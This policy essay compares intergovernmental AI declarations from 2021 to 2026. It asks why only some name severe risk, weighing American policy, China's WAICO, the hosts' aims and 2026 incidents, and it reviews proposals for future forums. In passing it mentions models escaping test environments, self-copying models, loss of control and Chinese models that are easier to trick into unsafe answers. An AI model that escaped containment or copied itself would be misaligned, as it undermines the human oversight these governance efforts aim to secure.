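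## Was the breadth of the agenda the cause, or were governments, hosts and events?

The breadth of the agenda explains little about why only some texts name severe risk. The number of governments that had to agree to a text and the host's aims fit the record better, and the incidents of 2026 explain some of the timing, but none of these explanations is enough alone.

### The texts side by side

The table covers 17 intergovernmental texts. One founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body in Shanghai that China proposed. For the UN and UNESCO texts, "yes" means a government let the text pass by consensus.

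| Text | Date | Governments at first | Breadth | CONTENT | COMMITMENT | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Nov 2021 | 193 | 11 | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Hiroshima Guiding Principles | Oct 2023 | 7 and the EU | 7 | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | Oct 2023 | 7 and the EU | 7 | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 and the EU | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
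| UN resolution 78/265 | Mar 2024 | 193 | 15 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | May 2024 | 10 and the EU | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 and the EU | 8 | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| UN resolution 78/311 | Jul 2024 | 193 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Global Digital Compact, AI part | Sep 2024 | 193 | 7 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Statement | Feb 2025 | 58 and the EU | 5 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
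| UN resolution 79/325 | Aug 2025 | 193 | 7 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | 87 and the EU | 7 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| G7 digital ministers' declaration | May 2026 | 7 and the EU | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| WAICO agreement | Jul 2026 | 29 | 6 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Call for Control | Sep 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | 1 | 3 | 1 | No | No |
| Paris Call | Nov 2026 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No | No |
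| Bridgetown Call to Action | Nov 2026 | No signatories | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | – |

The table omits the company pledge from Seoul because no government signed it. It also omits the statements by G7 leaders and by the French chair because they have no comparable count of subjects.

Texts that name specific hazards cover about four subjects on average, compared with about seven for texts that use only general safety words, as critics of broad agendas would expect. The pattern reverses for COMMITMENT, where texts that score 3 cover about seven subjects on average and texts that score 1 cover about six. That reversal deserves little weight because two of the 3s, for UNESCO and resolution 79/325, were given for tasks that need not involve severe risk.

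The texts divide more cleanly by number of governments. More than 28 governments backed eight of the texts from the start, and all eight score 1 for CONTENT. Eight others had 28 or fewer, and six of those score 3. Underdal's law would predict this, because each extra government may be the least enthusiastic one. But a host that wants many signatories may also choose mild wording before anyone has objected.

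Seventeen texts are too few to establish the cause. Even with only five possible causes (breadth, size of the group, American policy, the host's aims and recent events), each either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and many of the 17 texts share a combination with another. The host, the American administration, the breadth of the agenda and the number of signatories all changed between Bletchley and New Delhi. The texts also influence one another, because drafters reuse agreed language. A single text can also shift the averages. Without resolution 78/265, the general texts would cover an average of about six subjects instead of seven.

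Pairs of texts in which some of these factors stayed the same are more informative.

| Pair | What stayed the same | What differed | CONTENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 | Forum, members, year | Sponsor; breadth of 15 and 4 | 1 and 1 |
| Seoul leaders and Seoul ministers | Host, month | Group of 10 and 27; breadth of 3 and 8 | 1 and 3 |
| Paris Statement and Paris Call | Host | Breadth, signatories, recent events | 1 and 3 |
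| WAICO agreement and Call for Control | At least three signatories | Drafters, breadth, recent events | 1 and 3 |

A much shorter agenda made no difference in the first pair, and the longer text was stronger in the second. The Seoul pair also shows that a small group without China can write a short text that names no severe risk.

### American policy

The United States has consistently opposed international authority over AI since early 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" of technology and warned against cooperating with China, according to CEPA. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He repeated the point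 in New Delhi, arguing that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

President Donald Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promising to "encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A day later, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a new global structure (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, took a different position from the White House.

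These speeches attack global governance, but a text can name a danger without creating any form of global governance. In May 2026 the United States accepted the G7 digital ministers' reference to chemical, biological and radiological misuse. A month later Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release, according to Tanner and colleagues. Also in June, the State Department's Jacob Helberg saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues but opposed any framework from an international body, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

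The administration has also built a coalition around its own priorities through Pax Silica, an initiative meant to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. At the initiative's June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of growth through AI. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants said many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. A government that wants this reassurance has a reason not to press Washington for rules that Washington dislikes.

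This policy can't explain every score of 1, because two of the texts with that score date from the previous presidency: resolution 78/265, which the United States led, and the Seoul leaders' declaration, which it joined. The Paris Statement and the WAICO agreement also score 1, although the United States signed neither. French drafters may have softened the Paris text in the hope of an American signature, since the draft of 30 January 2025 came ten days after Trump took office, but no published draft or account confirms that they did.

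American policy fits the G7 leaders' texts better as an explanation. Their COMMITMENT score fell from 3 to 1 between June 2024 and June 2025, when the American administration changed but the group's size did not. But Canada, the 2025 host, also wanted to promote the use of AI. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration during the same visit in which Kratsios rejected global governance, though Common Dreams had expected it to stay out. Since the United States could endorse the declaration while holding that view, the declaration cannot have required much of it.

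### China, developing countries and the Shanghai organisation

China presents AI as a question of equal access. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, defended each country's right to choose its own technology, promoted open-source models and warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique", according to ABC News. Over five years, Beijing is offering developing countries 5,000 training places, AI centres run with six regional groupings, and a weather warning system for 30 countries, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

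Beijing also has a commercial motive. The economist Alicia García Herrero, in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), argued that Beijing wants open-weight models to become the global default, because cost and access matter more in poorer countries than small gains in performance. Strict international limits on open-weight models would hinder that plan.

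WAICO is the institution built on this agenda. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more had signed by the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). In November China became the first of 38 founding members to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

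The lawyer Magliveras (2026) went through the agreement article by article. It has four purposes:

- human-centred AI that is available to all
- wider cooperation and a non-discriminatory environment for development
- a smaller gap in access to AI
- joint action on AI risks, with the promotion of "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI"

The agreement scores 1 on CONTENT because of its last purpose. It also scores 1 on COMMITMENT, because WAICO's listed functions, such as matching supply with demand and coordinating technical standards, include no specific safety task. The agreement covers only civilian AI.

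WAICO's Council seeks consensus first, but can then decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 38 founders join, a meeting needs 26 of them, and 18 votes can carry a decision. WAICO could therefore adopt a severe-risk provision over one member's objections, even China's. Its founders still wrote general language into the agreement, so the usual explanation, that one government can veto a consensus text, doesn't account for what they expect WAICO to do.

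Observers disagree about how much WAICO matters. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised called it an "optics exercise" with few African members. The claim about African membership seems to conflict with The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which counted ten African countries among the founders. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, saw WAICO mainly as a framework for projects that China already runs with individual countries. In Blablová's reading, it treats AI safety as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. But Blablová thought it could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter tests of Chinese models, some of which are easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones.

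Chinese officials do speak about severe risk. In his speech in Shanghai that week, Xi called for keeping AI "secure and controllable". An official call to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur" appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI. In the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, China asked countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). A Fudan University scholar found fifteen propositions in the statement (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, 2026), so it is another broad text with room for frontier AI. But China wrote it as chair, and the other countries at the conference did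 not have to agree to the wording.

Developing countries have their own reasons to put access first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes them as dependent on technology they neither develop nor fully control, and as choosing between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. That dependence also leaves them with little say over standards. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the General Assembly that a handful of companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN.

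These priorities have not stopped the same governments from supporting action on severe risk. Kenya and South Africa (Magliveras) and Kazakhstan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026) were among WAICO's first signatories. All three signed the Call for Control two months later. They accepted China's text on access and Norway and Finland's text on human control, so the contents seem to have depended more on who wrote the draft than on what these three would accept.

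Russia's position would be a harder obstacle. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that people must keep control over what AI does, but that each state should choose its own controls and any dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus (谭). Under those conditions, a text could mention human control, but attaching an international test or inspection to it would be difficult.

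### What France and India wanted as hosts

France used the 2025 Paris summit to attract investment. It announced €109 billion for AI, and CEPA described a main stage full of spending plans. That February, the head of the summit called catastrophic risks science fiction. In September 2026 President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that France still meant to take part in the race to build frontier models, but he now added that countries must build "the capacity to audit these models". His foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and called for international regulation.

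France's economic ambition therefore stayed the same while its treatment of severe risk changed. This counts against the idea that a host focused on growth must keep the subject out. It also means that France's role as host does not explain either text. The texts depended on the French government's purpose for each meeting, which changed within 21 months.

India wanted a declaration that almost everyone would endorse. Common Dreams reported that on the day before publication, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was "huge consensus" on the text and that India was "just trying to maximize the number" of supporters. He hoped for more than 80. A host that will measure success by the number of signatories has good reason to leave out sentences that somebody might refuse, although this last search for signatures cannot have weakened the text, because the wording was already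 final. CEPA likewise concluded that the New Delhi Declaration's wide support was "by design", because its voluntary tools and principles create no firm expectations about tests, disclosure or liability.

India had endorsed the severe-risk wording at Bletchley and at Seoul, where other governments wrote the drafts. The wording changed when India wrote the draft, and the same could be said of France. A host can leave a subject out by itself but needs the other governments' agreement to put one in. Britain will test this in 2027, when it leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to its presidency and seek a single set of global standards.

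### Before and after the incidents

Governments can evidently name severe risk without a recent disaster, which weakens the case that shocks were the main cause of such wording. The three texts in the table that came after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 all score 3 for CONTENT, but so do four earlier ones: the Hiroshima Code, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the G7 digital ministers' declaration of May 2026.

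The incidents did affect which danger they named, since loss of control entered the G7's 2026 texts only in October. The Security Council debated AI in September 2025 and September 2026, but only the second meeting was specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems. Evidence alone had mattered less, since the New Delhi Declaration ignored the latest International AI Safety Report.

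The incidents do not seem to have persuaded governments that had opposed international control. Kratsios told the Security Council much the same thing in 2026 as in 2025. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from 5 speakers four years earlier. Over such a long period, the increase mostly reflects the spread of AI since 2022, and many of the speakers were concerned with access.

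Company lobbying may have shaped the Call for Control as much as the attack did. Hallas (2026) noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the call echoed a proposal by Anthropic for a global AI body. Washington and Beijing had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, two months before the attack (Fortune, 2026). The incidents may still explain why their September deal was about incidents.

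The effect of a shock may also fade. If the 2027 texts return to general language after a year without major incidents, that will suggest the earlier incidents prompted the specific language. If the texts still name the specific hazards under new hosts, the cause is more likely to be something lasting.

### Do present harms deserve the space?

Some people would argue that a text loses nothing important when it drops severe risk, because present harms already have victims and governments know something about how to reduce them. Chatham House picked out several such harms from the UN Scientific Panel's report, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, sexual violence using deepfakes, and the environmental impact of data centres. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. On this view,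 a minister who can get only one paragraph into the text should use it for the children whom AI is harming now, since nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is.

The usual reply is that governments can deal with both. One speaker in a UN transcript listed access, safety and sustainability side by side. Access included affordable computing power and training, and safety included common approaches to testing and risk assessment. The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Ministerial Statement support this reply because each names both everyday and severe harms. The Scientific Panel, which had planned briefs on child safety and the environment, also produced one on AI agents.

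But the speech's examples under safety were human rights, life-and-death decisions and children's products, so severe risk can go unmentioned even when safety has its own heading.

The disagreement depends mainly on which resource is scarce. There is always room in a declaration for another paragraph, so wording on children's safety need not displace wording on biological weapons. Specialist staff are scarcer. An agency with five people who can evaluate models may have to choose between testing for abusive images and testing for dangerous biological knowledge, and it will probably choose the harm the public has already seen. But some of the work overlaps. The same incident register can record a deepfake campaign and an AI agent's break-in, and inspectors need access to a company's model to check for either kind of harm.

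## How could a broad forum keep severe risk on its agenda?

Severe risk would be hardest for a broad forum to drop if a rule automatically returned it to the agenda, whoever was hosting. None of the AI forums has such a rule. Researchers, officials and the head of an AI company have proposed ways to protect the subject, but each could cause its own problem.

| Proposal | Put forward by | Problem it should prevent | Problem it may create |
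|---|---|---|---|
| A separate summit track for advanced AI | Velasco and colleagues | A new host drops the subject | Countries outside the track reject its results |
| Small meetings first, large ones later | Chatham House | Too many subjects compete in one room | The large forums never adopt the results |
| Narrow agreements | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | A dispute over one subject blocks the rest | Governments treat a minimal promise as enough |
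| A formal channel from scientists to diplomats, and a common safety baseline | Finlay and Bogantes Zamora | Governments pass over the evidence | Governments try to control the scientists |
| Capacity-building tied to safety tests | António Guterres, among others | Poorer countries see no reason to take part | The help goes to other uses |

### A separate track at the summits

Velasco and colleagues wrote their advice before the Paris summit of February 2025, when France was already planning sessions on work and culture. They feared that such a wide scope would draw the summits into general disputes, for example over social media. They recommended keeping advanced AI, which is close to what "frontier AI" means here, as the only theme or at least as a core track. They compared these options:

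| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The host invites; fixed members who meet set criteria; a core group plus guests; open to all | A core group for advanced AI, and a wider group for public benefits |
| Agenda | The host decides; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts plan together; an international steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together, and a committee of the core group keeps a plan for several years |
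| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting of the core group | Yearly, with the interim meeting |

Members of the core track would set its agenda, and any joint declaration would focus on that track. The host would choose the subjects of the public-benefits track. Countries would qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, experts or regulation. Leading companies could attend as observers.

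This arrangement might have helped at Paris. If a multi-year plan had included the thresholds promised at Seoul, the French organisers would have had to take them up or explain why not. But hosts would keep final authority over what their summit produced, so France could still have left the thresholds out of the statement. Successive hosts who plan together can also repeat an omission. The arrangement would have had France, India and Switzerland plan the 2026 summit together, and neither France nor India put severe risk in the declaration it drafted.

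The suggested core group has 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK, the US and five EU countries. All of them endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so all have already accepted a text that uses the word "catastrophic". But the US or China could still refuse a stronger text. A smaller group also doesn't always write a stronger text. At Seoul, the leaders' text was less specific than the one from the larger group of ministers.

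None of the 16 proposed core members is in Africa or Latin America. Kenya is missing even though it helped found the network of safety institutes. Switzerland is also missing, and it could not have hosted the 2027 summit under the proposed rules because only core members would be eligible. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that a selective group could look like "a small club of rich countries" deciding for everyone else, but replied that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI questions.

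Separate tracks would also make issue linkage harder. A government that wanted computing power would negotiate in one track, while the governments that wanted tests of frontier models met in the other. Severe risk would no longer compete with other subjects, but its advocates would lose the chance to gain supporters by linking it to them.

The main drawbacks are the need for a small permanent staff and an extra meeting each year, and some loss of freedom for the host. That loss could matter most, because early hosts put their leaders' prestige behind the summits partly for the chance to shape them. Velasco and colleagues warned that too much structure could weaken that commitment.

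### Working on a small scale first

Chatham House suggested moving the difficult work out of the summits. Experts or neighbouring countries would develop and test solutions in small meetings, then bring them to the large forums for wider support. Some such efforts already exist, including work on technical standards for AI safety and a civil society project to agree on "red lines" for dangers such as bioterrorism. Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland could then promote the results. This costs little because it needs no new institution.

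The Call for Control similarly brought a small group's subject to the larger Bridgetown summit within about two months, but neither the United States nor China had signed the first version. Small meetings make it easier to agree on wording, but they do not persuade a government that objects to the policy.

Chatham House recognised this limit and added that small groups could repeat the imbalances of power that already hamper AI governance. It also warned that a crisis might come before good international rules were in place, and advised supporters to prepare strategies for one. The possibility of an early crisis may be the best argument for starting with small groups. After the July attack on Hugging Face, governments had no agreed thresholds or test methods to adopt. A small group that had already developed these could have offered them to governments.

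### One promise at a time

According to Xinhua, Amodei proposed that the Security Council pursue narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed a system that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's promises. His third proposal was common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a way to notify other countries of AI incidents that affect global security.

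A narrow agreement would keep severe risk out of a larger package that could fail as a whole, as the package at the nuclear treaty's 2026 review did. But the proposed ban would change little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method, and it has no inspectors. The ban as described also applies to whoever uses AI to make a weapon, so a developer could comply without testing its models. Verification and common tests would put duties on developers, including Amodei's own company, but the United States would probably object to them as international control.

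Incident reporting looks like a more useful subject for a narrow agreement. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman wanted quick, accurate classification of incidents and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. Xinhua reported that, in Bridgetown, Guterres wanted more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. The United States and China already have their own agreement on incidents.

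Governments may cite any narrow agreement as proof that they have dealt with the danger. Under a reporting agreement, for instance, they would learn that a model had escaped its test environment, but no one would have to prevent the next escape. A fixed date for reviewing the agreement would at least put the remaining questions back on the forum's agenda.

### From scientists to diplomats

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the safety session in Geneva, want a formal channel between the UN's Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue before the next meeting in May 2027. The Panel already presents its yearly report at the Dialogue, so a new channel would have to do more than deliver findings. They left its form open, but it could be a rule requiring the Dialogue's co-chairs to answer each of the Panel's main findings in public. Such a rule would have required the 2026 co-chairs to respond to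 the Panel's warning about catastrophic harm.

The drawback is that governments have more reason to influence scientists whose findings have consequences. The General Assembly appoints the Panel's members, so a government that disliked a finding could oppose the reappointment of those who wrote it. A duty to answer the Panel's findings would create less pressure than a duty to follow its advice.

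The two also asked the UN to develop a common safety baseline, grounded in human rights law and built from the OECD's AI principles, the Hiroshima Code, the company pledge from Seoul, UNESCO's Recommendation and technical standards. A baseline made of agreed language should be easier to accept than a new text, but its treatment of severe risk would depend on how the drafters combined the sources. If they kept only what all the sources share, biological weapons and self-copying models would drop out, because UNESCO's Recommendation mentions neither. If they took the strictest provision on each subject, the Hiroshima Code's list of hazards would survive, but more governments would find something to object to.

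Finlay and Bogantes Zamora call these "no regret" actions with no downside. That description seems too optimistic for the channel and the baseline, but it fits their other two requests better. One is a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for poorer participants to attend. The other is a few cross-border "sandboxes", in which regulators from several countries try out AI systems together under supervision. Financial regulators already work this way through a global network.

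### Tying help to safety tests

Capacity-building gives poorer countries a reason to stay in a forum, but it helps keep severe risk on the agenda only if the help and the safety work depend on each other. Governments could link the two loosely by putting both in one document. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a roadmap with six annexes. One annex would contain a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Another would offer regional centres, shared computing power, data in more languages and possibly a voluntary fund. More than 150 countries have no large data centre for AI, which gives many governments an interest in this help.

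As in the Tokyo Round, separate annexes would let a government accept the computing power and ignore the tests. Camelli and de Mooij also want annexes that governments can negotiate, but the Dialogue does not negotiate texts. The Assembly would have to change the Dialogue's mandate or hold the negotiations elsewhere.

A forum could tie safety to benefits more closely by making access to safety testing itself the benefit. It could share test methods and results and train testers, which would provide the trusted evaluation that the leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted for every region. Suppose a safety institute in Nairobi regularly received the results of biological and cyber tests on the models that Kenyan banks and hospitals use. Kenya would then lose those results if a later host dropped the testing programme. Training testers would also cost much less than building data centres.

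Such a programme would have to limit what it shared, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. Signatories of the Paris Call promised to publish only "non-sensitive" findings. If too many findings were withheld as sensitive, poorer countries would receive little more than reassurance, as Pakistan complained in Geneva.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described a much stricter bargain. An international agency would share access to AI and its benefits, develop safeguards, and monitor whether countries followed them. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced AI chips. This import rule might be enforceable because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies. A government that broke its promise would lose the benefit, whereas a paragraph in a declaration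 would remain.

The agency could lose its legitimacy because of the same strictness. A country with no frontier developer might lose access to chips for its universities because it had not set up rules for frontier models. Belfield expected the institutions to take years or decades to build, and noted that the case for them would weaken if developers found ways to make advanced models with much less computing power. The plan also relied on the AI summits to develop the safeguards, but they have not taken up that task since Seoul.

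### New York and Geneva in 2027

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, explains that the Global Dialogue's new co-chairs will have to work towards common understandings on priority areas when it meets in New York in early May 2027. Their choice of areas will largely determine how much attention severe risk receives. Xinhua reported that Guterres wanted governments to use the Dialogue and the Panel to agree on his proposed baselines for frontier AI.

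At a workshop held immediately after the first Dialogue, some participants asked to know more about how organisers shape the agenda, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They also asked for progress on red lines and a "principle of controllability" before the New York meeting. Their other priorities included money for poorer countries, language and the environment, so the co-chairs will hear many competing requests.

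The next AI summit follows seven weeks later, on 21 and 22 June in Geneva. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of preparations. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will not influence the agenda.

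These plans leave room for severe risk but don't mention it. The word "use" could be a problem because it may not cover testing, and the July attack began during a test. When the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the summit's dates, he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also promised to emphasise the participation of developing countries.

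Swiss politicians are asking for more. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, the Green member of parliament Gerhard Andrey (2026) called for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, along with standards and independent testing. Andrey wants countries to negotiate rules for the greatest AI risks in Geneva, as they do for large banks in Basel. Members of every parliamentary group have backed a motion calling for this ambition and the money to pursue it, and the government has recommended accepting it. This support is stronger evidence of a change than Andrey's impression that ministers have become more ambitious, because Andrey is campaigning for the motion.

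The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, and Switzerland has said it looks forward to working with the Emirates (Swissinfo, 2026). The Emirates signed the Call for Control, so it has already accepted wording on human control of frontier models. If the two governments planned together, they could start a testing programme in Geneva and review it a year later. The Swiss government has so far described the intended results as partnerships, initiatives and "joint approaches", and a testing programme would fit that description even without a summit declaration.
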